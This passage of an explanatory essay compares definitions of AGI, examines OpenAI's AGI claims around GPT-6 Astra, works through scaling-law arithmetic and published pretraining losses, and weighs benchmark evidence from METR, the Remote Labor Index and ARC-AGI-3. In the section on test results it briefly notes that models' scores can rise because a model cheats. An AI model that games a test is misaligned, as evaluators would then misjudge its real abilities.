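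Bennett instead defines AGI as "a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Such an artificial scientist would have to choose its own priorities, plan and run useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has. System A is more adaptable than system B if, after accounting for the time and energy each needs, A can complete every task B can and others besides.

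That rule can't rank every pair. If A can prove theorems that B can't, and B can repair pumps that A can't, neither counts as more adaptable. Taken literally, the rule would also disqualify the machine for being unable to learn a single task that scientists can learn, which is a harsher standard than anyone applies to scientists.

### One system under all five

Suppose an LLM agent proves major theorems, finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and answers everyday questions about as well as current chat assistants. But it keeps no lasting memory of its work, so it starts every job afresh. It also can't run a household, because it can't cook, clean, or keep track from week to week of what the family needs.

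| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Not on this evidence | Mathematics and software are a small part of paid work, and many other jobs need physical skill or a memory of past clients |
| Graded levels (Morris and colleagues) | Level 1, yes; level 2, doubtful | It is broad enough for level 1, but generality includes learning new skills, and it loses whatever it learns |
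| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It gets 0 out of 10 for memory storage, so it can't score above 90 |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Its achievements can't settle this | The answer depends on how much training it needed and how quickly it picks up unfamiliar tasks |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | No | Scientists build on their earlier experiments and can learn to do things this system can't, such as running a household |

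The system clearly meets only the standard for "Emerging AGI", which ChatGPT had already met in 2023. Proving the theorems does surprisingly little to help it qualify for a higher level, because that would make it superhuman or close to it in one subject, while the general levels depend on performance across most tasks. Mathematics is worth at most 10 points in the ten-ability score, and GPT-5 already had all of them.

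A system's memory affects whether it counts as AGI under more of these definitions than its ability to do housework does. Cooking and cleaning count under Bennett's definition, and under the economic definition if it includes physical work at all. The definitions from Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave out physical tasks, but remembering the family's needs would still be relevant to both.

Suppose the developers let the agent write notes in a file and read them before its next job. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism, so good enough notes could remove the main obstacle to level 2. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give the notes less credit. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a long working memory or an external search to make up for missing long-term storage, and they expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that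 need weeks of accumulated context. Two careful people could therefore watch the same agent do the same work and disagree about whether it is close to AGI. More testing might show how well the notes work without settling whether they should count.

### The claims around GPT-6

OpenAI's leaders used to avoid naming a moment when AGI would arrive. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". In April 2026 he published new company principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less about AGI and more about present concerns. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by July he was saying on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then a recent model, was near the threshold.

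Brockman went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. Asked whether Astra marked its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which he left it "up to the reader to decide" and then added, "I think we're there."

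News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI itself was calling Astra AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially doing so. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company said the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI, and cited the charter's definition. According to Siegler, Brockman didn't settle the matter when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Without the old trigger in its agreement with Microsoft, a declaration commits OpenAI to very little, and Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

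OpenAI's demonstrations don't establish that Astra meets the charter's definition. According to Fried, they showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI also says that Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. This is an impressive range of computer work, but the definition refers to "most economically valuable work", and a list of examples can't show what proportion of that work Astra can do. Fried adds that it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

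Two weeks after the launch, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* collected replies from three researchers, who each had a different view of what, if anything, was missing.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general though barely articulate. Predicting text requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. A person who loses language through brain damage may still be able to play chess or do maths, but he argues that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and other abilities. Morris and colleagues had already responded to the 2023 essay in which he and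 Peter Norvig first made this case. They agree that generality is crucial but also require reliable performance, so a model that can attempt any calculation but often gets it wrong doesn't yet qualify as AGI.

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to the resources large language models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. This standard is close to Chollet's but stricter, because it requires more than human efficiency. The objection doesn't apply under the ten-ability definition, which ignores how much a system read before the test.

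Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it still lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd argument against AGI, because a machine that could do everything an accomplished researcher can, and faster, would surely meet any definition based on human ability. Goertzel has presumably tried Astra only on his own kind of work, so his experience doesn't show that it is such a machine. His point about creativity is more serious, though hard to test.

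Much of this disagreement would remain if everyone accepted the same facts about Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Bach, for example, could agree on every test score and still give opposite answers. Agüera y Arcas suspects that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. One definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected supports his suspicion about superintelligence, since it requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

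### Whether the term is too vague or too self-serving

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) is more critical of the varied definitions, arguing that they mostly suit whoever is trying to build AGI. It calls AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has admitted that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office. The most precise definition Hanna and Bender found was the profit threshold in the Microsoft agreement, which does not measure intelligence.

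Their larger concern is that the term lets people avoid social and political problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said not to worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender want listeners to ask which problems such a promise hides. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that if AGI is always about to arrive, there is always a reason to pay for more computing power, and governments have an excuse to delay dealing with the effects of present systems.

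AI Now compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a programme that spent a billion dollars of US government money on general advances in AI and, by AI Now's account, failed even on its own terms. The comparison is only partly fair, because companies such as Anthropic now have large revenues. But Anthropic has also committed to spending far more than it earns on future computing capacity, probably partly because investors hope for much more capable AI.

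A better definition of AGI does much more to answer the charge of vagueness than the charge of self-interest. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their tests to replace a "constantly moving goalpost" with tasks that anyone can give a model and grade. They accept that two graders may arrive at different scores, but a grader has to say which tasks the model failed, and others can repeat those tasks. Their group includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, along with Schmidt and researchers from more than twenty institutions. People who disagree about how close AGI is still agreed on what would count as AGI, which is some evidence that the term needn't be empty.

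The graded levels answer the charge of vagueness less fully, since they still need a test, and they are more open to the charge of self-interest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits the levels with making breadth explicit and avoiding a simple yes-or-no dispute. But it notes that Google DeepMind wrote the framework and remains linked to the choice of benchmarks, certification and later revisions. A company that builds the systems would then help decide when they qualify. An outside body could do this instead, but someone would have to persuade the companies to accept its decisions.

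Executives can use the term loosely however it is defined. Hanna and Bender's objection to that use is well founded, and Brockman's remarks in September 2026 fit their description well. Their objection is much weaker against a researcher who names a definition and reports a result for each of its parts. Other people can check such a claim, though it may be wrong or rest on the wrong measurements.

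## The argument that scaling language models leads to general intelligence

People who believe that research on LLMs will produce a system that meets a given definition of AGI may be making any of three claims. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't refute the other two.

The boldest claim is that developers can reach AGI by scaling alone, keeping today's design and training methods and adding computing power and data. A more cautious claim is that LLMs will become AGI with additions, such as a lasting memory, tools and more training by trial and error. A third claim is that LLMs, and the research that goes into building them, will give people the means to find whatever is missing, even if the eventual AGI is not an LLM.

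| Claim | End product | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone is enough | A larger model of the present kind | A necessary ability that stays flat as models grow |
| LLMs with additions are enough | An LLM with memory, tools and further training | A necessary ability that no addition supplies |
| LLM research finds the rest | Possibly something quite different | Models that speed up routine work but never help find new methods |

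Public statements often don't make clear which claim the speaker means. Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said that the field would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Taken literally, his remark denies only that scaling alone is enough. Someone who believes in LLMs with additions could agree with it, though LeCun doubts those too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. He therefore gives some weight to all three claims, though probably not much to scaling alone.

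### Five premises

The argument that this research leads to AGI has five premises:

1. Abilities rise predictably with computing power, data and better methods.
2. These inputs can keep growing for long enough.
3. The rise on tests reflects general ability.
4. Such training can learn everything that general intelligence needs.
5. If it cannot, research done with and by these models will supply the rest.

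The conclusion needs premises 1 to 3 and either premise 4 or premise 5. If "such training" in premise 4 means only more of what developers do now, the argument supports the claim about scaling alone. If the phrase also covers memory, tools and new kinds of training, the argument supports the claim about LLMs with additions. Premise 5 corresponds to the claim about research.

Refuting premise 4 therefore rules out only one of two routes to AGI. Refuting premise 3 would weaken the argument more, because a model that merely looks capable on tests probably can't do the missing research either. What counts as "long enough" in premise 2 depends on the definition of AGI. Reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks would presumably take less growth than building Bennett's artificial scientist.

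Premise 1 also combines model size and data, which a company can increase by spending more, with better methods, which depend on ideas that nobody can order or predict the timing of. Researchers have formulas for the effect of size and data but only a track record for better methods, so "predictably" is a weaker claim about methods.

Training records and spending figures are a fairly direct test of premises 1 and 2. The other three premises need different evidence, discussed later.

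### The 2022 formula

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. As developers increase a model's size, its data and its computing power, its loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained:

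L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4 ÷ 4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the data term is 0.163. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. With ten times the computing power, a developer could make both the model and the dataset about 3.16 times larger, since 3.16 squared is about 10.

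| Computing power | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Each removes a little under a third of the remaining loss above E, so the drops get smaller even though each increase is ten times as large as the one before.

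Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only 0.072, less than 4% of the total, but a drop that small can reflect a large improvement. Loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens, so small differences build up over a passage. Lowering it by 0.072 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times as probable under the model. The average can also hide large changes on a few tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a familiar phrase, and a few are hard, such as the result of a calculation. If a model improved on only one token in thirty, raising the probability of the right answer there from 10% to 90%, its average loss would fall by about 0.07, and it would be far more useful.

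OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had a similar explanation and thought of pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models. To predict unseen text better, a model has to find more of the structure behind it, and that structure helps with other tasks too. This explains why a small drop in loss can matter, but nobody can use it to predict which hard tokens a larger model will get right.

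The original fit is too dated to predict the loss of a 2026 model. It describes one kind of network, trained on DeepMind's text in 2022, and leaves out reinforcement learning. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, which imply that the same tenfold step lowers the loss by about 0.05 rather than 0.07.

The paper's main lesson, which was about method as much as size, has held up better. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same computing power as Chinchilla. The formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.99. Dividing the same computing power better between size and data lowers the loss by nearly 0.06, almost as much as using ten times the computing power would.

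### OpenAI's pretraining record

Companies used to keep the losses of their largest models secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained). The models run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness what a model has learned by predicting data, so progress in prediction is the key thing to follow. His chart uses "log-perplexity," another name for pretraining loss.

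In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had measured every model on the same held-out text, taken from its own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the total fall in the earlier period, roughly 0.07 over a little more than three years, would take less than six months.

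Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If a company doubled the computing power of its training runs every year, a formula like Chinchilla's would give a slightly smaller drop each time. For size alone to produce a drop seven times as large, computing power would have to grow at least 128-fold (2⁷) in a year. So unless the measurement is wrong, something besides steady growth in size must have changed.

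The bend in the curve might be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that welcomes the release, reports a worry that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. The held-out sample is small and consists of code, which newer models see more of in training.

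Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some reassurance about the code. He measured 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixes were closely correlated, and his main result was nearly the same whichever he used. He didn't test OpenAI's models, though, so the company's own sample could still have a quirk.

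### Better methods or sheer size

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR overlooked the obvious explanation that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, it finished a model that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs.

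If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. Over the four years, METR's two lines average a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. That would still be steady progress, but not a lasting acceleration.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check on this, since OpenAI's troubles wouldn't affect them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, ending with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. A single sharp drop in loss at a second company is modest evidence that the recent gains aren't just OpenAI recovering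 from earlier troubles.

The same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more computing power. These models therefore took at most ten times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and possibly less than twice as much.

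McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for exceptions. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov writes that the strongest models, such as Fable, may well have used more. He guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 are worth about three times the computing power. By the 2022 formula, a threefold gain would lower Chinchilla's loss by about half as much as a tenfold one. If both guesses are correct, size still matters a good deal for the strongest models.

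Better methods and larger runs are also hard to separate even in principle, because many new methods help little in small models and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design saves 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A developer who did only the small run would have discarded the design. Methods that seem to help can also turn out not to. When Raffel's group retested published improvements to the transformer, most gave no benefit.

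OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much larger models and better methods each contributed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same points plotted against training computation. If the 2026 models lay on the old line, their size would explain the improvement. If they lay below it, OpenAI would have found better methods. For now, the best evidence that methods accounted for much of the improvement is McCandlish's disclosure, which comes from a different company.

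### Abilities at the same loss

Premise 1 is about abilities, but loss is only a proxy for them, and a model can do very badly on loss while being highly capable. Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z, as do Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The model's loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to some real text, yet it could be brilliant at everything else.

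In ordinary models, the link between pretraining loss and capability is close but far from exact. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had nearly the same loss from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, yet GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable than GPT-4. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

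Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's best score on this index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 in December, while the company's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. A flat pretraining loss is therefore not enough to conclude that progress has stopped.

Ivanov measured how much of the progress is independent of loss. He predicted each of his 19 models' scores on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date:

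score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant *c*, the improvement over time among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year. The best models with downloadable weights were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of their progress did not depend on lower loss, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may also come from training aimed at the kinds of question on the tests, which is a problem for premise 3.

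Post-training doesn't raise every score at the same rate. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability around when developers turned to reasoning models, and found none in the measure based on WeirdML. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, abilities rise fastest where developers train for them, which is a narrower improvement than a general rise.

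Developers can also use more computing power when a model is answering, usually by letting it reason for longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) finds that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did on any one task in training. Tillman thinks this is recent and that AI companies are still learning how to do it. The size of training runs does not measure this kind of progress.

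So premise 1 holds, but more loosely than its supporters sometimes claim. For a fixed method, researchers can predict loss from size and data quite well, and Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Researchers are much worse at predicting particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart, in a remark that Don't Worry About the Vase reprints. Someone relying on the premise can expect better models next year, but can't use the chart to predict when a model will be able to run a household or a laboratory.

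### How far the inputs can grow

Money is the clearest limit on premise 2. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the pace that Josh You reported, it would rise from about $40 billion a year now to $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two and almost $2.6 trillion after three, which is around 8% of US GDP. Unless AI revenue grows to match, spending can't keep growing this fast for more than about two more years.

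Training runs could keep growing for a while after spending slowed, because each run uses only a small part of a company's computing power. If H100 chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million, or just over 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. All of Anthropic's chips together could finish that run in about four days, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the company's capacity at the end of 2025.

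No company could use all its chips for one training run, because the chips are in different places and customers are using many of them. But companies could clearly do larger runs than they do now. They hold back partly because a larger model costs more each time a customer uses it, and partly because a very large run leaves fewer chips for experiments.

Electricity and chip manufacturing are tighter limits further ahead. In its 2024 forecast *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip production. A run of that size would be 2,000 times McCandlish's figure and, under the 2022 formula, would remove about two thirds of the remaining loss above E. The forecast is two years old and depends on companies being willing to pay, so it is better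 read as an estimate of the physical limit than as a prediction.

Training text may run short before then. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ needs more than 800 trillion. Another Epoch AI study from 2024 estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be a third of that or three times as much. The data term is also the larger of the two penalties in the formula. If a developer could never get more than 18 trillion tokens, that term would stay at about 0.08 however large the model became.

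Developers have several ways around a shortage of human data. They can reuse text, add images and video, or have models write new training material, which Anthropic already does. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no new human text, only tasks whose answers a program can check. Such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and code but much scarcer in management or nursing. A shortage of human data could therefore leave a model's abilities more uneven without stopping progress in mathematics and code.

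Companies may also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for a similar reason. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

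A six-week delay hardly affects the argument about whether LLM research leads to AGI. A long, binding limit would matter more, but limiting pretraining alone would leave other routes open. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. Ivanov estimates that models with downloadable weights would keep improving at about half their present speed. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, premise 2 would need very little further growth in pretraining, but they offer no measurement of how far post-training can go.

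The inputs to scaling can probably keep growing quickly for a few more years, with money the most likely to run out first. Whether that is long enough to reach general intelligence depends on how much models still have to learn, which no scaling formula includes.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, did as much as anyone to show that scaling works, but in late 2025 he argued that the era of scaling was ending. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the scale is so large, he said, the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

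He was right about the years just before he spoke, at least at OpenAI. Pretraining loss had barely fallen since GPT-4, and the large gains came from a new way of training models to reason. If anything, the age of scaling ended earlier than he said. McCandlish's account of 2026 also fits his view well, since it attributes many of that year's gains to better algorithms.

If his claim means that the old pretraining recipe was exhausted, the results from 2026 count against it. Next-token prediction began to improve again, and quickly. Raschka describes the work behind this as fairly boring, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. It is research, but it didn't produce the kind of new principle that people usually imagine when they hear that scaling is over.

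Sutskever's division of history also makes research and scaling sound more separate than they are. The Chinchilla result came from research into how to scale. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a new idea that companies then scaled up, much as one would expect from Sutton's lesson about general methods.

Sutskever's view is therefore a serious objection to the claim that scaling alone is enough, which few of the companies' own recent gains fit. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that LLMs with additions are enough, because research produces such additions. It is compatible with the claim that LLM research will find whatever else is needed. People who hold that claim would also expect an age of research with big computers, and would add that the models will do more and more of the research. Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods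 as early as 2027.

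## What test results show about general ability

Premise 3 is that rising test scores reflect general ability. But scores can also rise because a model has seen the answers, because its developers trained it on very similar questions, or because it cheats. The most relevant results therefore come from work that is hard to prepare for, such as long software tasks, freelance commissions, games with unstated rules and open problems in mathematics.

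### METR's time horizons

METR measures models by their *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

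METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, and that agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours.

For its earlier set of 228 tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. It averaged the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR lacked usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead. Each agent then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

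ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to that agent. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ t equals α/β. If α were 7 and β were 1, the horizon would be 2⁷, or 128, minutes. With the same α and β, the left side is 1.39 for an 80% chance of success, so log₂ t is 5.61 and t is about 49 minutes.

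GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the trend continues. A 160-hour task, about four weeks of full-time work, is 5.9 times as long as a 27-hour one. That is 2.57 doublings, which at 3.6 months each take 9.2 months, so such tasks would come within reach around the end of August 2027. The calculation assumes that:

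- horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months;
- 27 hours is the right starting point;
- the step from 27 to 160 hours is no harder than earlier steps of the same ratio;
- the task resembles METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program;
- succeeding half the time is good enough.

The doubling time is the best supported of these, at least for the past. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would shift the date by less than a month.

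The starting point is much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error in the 27-hour figure would put the date anywhere from April 2027 to January 2028. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the human times for the newer tasks are also mostly estimates. Collecting better times would be expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

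Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal ratios of task length are equal steps in difficulty, as METR's formula assumes, by refitting the data with a curve that could bend. Tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grew tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, the relation was close to METR's straight line, which mildly supports the calculation. But only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR itself called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set, and the shape of the curve at 160 hours is unknown.

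Anyone who needs more than 50% reliability will have to wait longer. With the invented numbers above, 80% reliability would come about five months later.

Agents can already do some tasks of this length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a METR staff member, mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but far better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Both kinds of program have unusually exact specifications, so an agent can keep testing its own work. A horizon is therefore a poor guide to any single task, as an agent may succeed at a longer one or fail at a shorter one.

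### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance jobs because, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, tests of isolated skills show little about how much work AI can take over. Its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, people at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, compare the agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

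| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of those tested at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first three rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent is well ahead of its nearest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which are both at about 21% in Anthropic's table. Some of the rise came from better software that the Center for AI Safety used around the models in mid-2026.

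This is good evidence for premise 3. The projects come from many trades, a client once paid for each one, and an agent that does most of a job well but gets one part wrong probably fails. Training for one kind of question wouldn't take an agent from completing 6 projects to completing 99.

The rate is still a share of these 240 projects, not of jobs or wages. Clients hand out this sort of freelance work because they can describe it in a brief and receive the result as files. Most of a nurse's or a manager's work isn't like that, and neither is any job in which this month's decisions depend on last month's conversations. The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work", and the best agent falls short of half even on these projects. But the human level is also below 100%, because if a second freelancer redid all 240 projects, the judges would presumably prefer the original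 on quite a few.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is the newest in a series of reasoning tests that François Chollet began in 2019. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

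The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games, not selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

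ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of surrounding software. The standard version lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,100 | 98.6% for about $17,300 |
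| High | 54.8% for about $40,700 | 99.9% for about $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for about $38,200 | 98.0% for about $21,300 |
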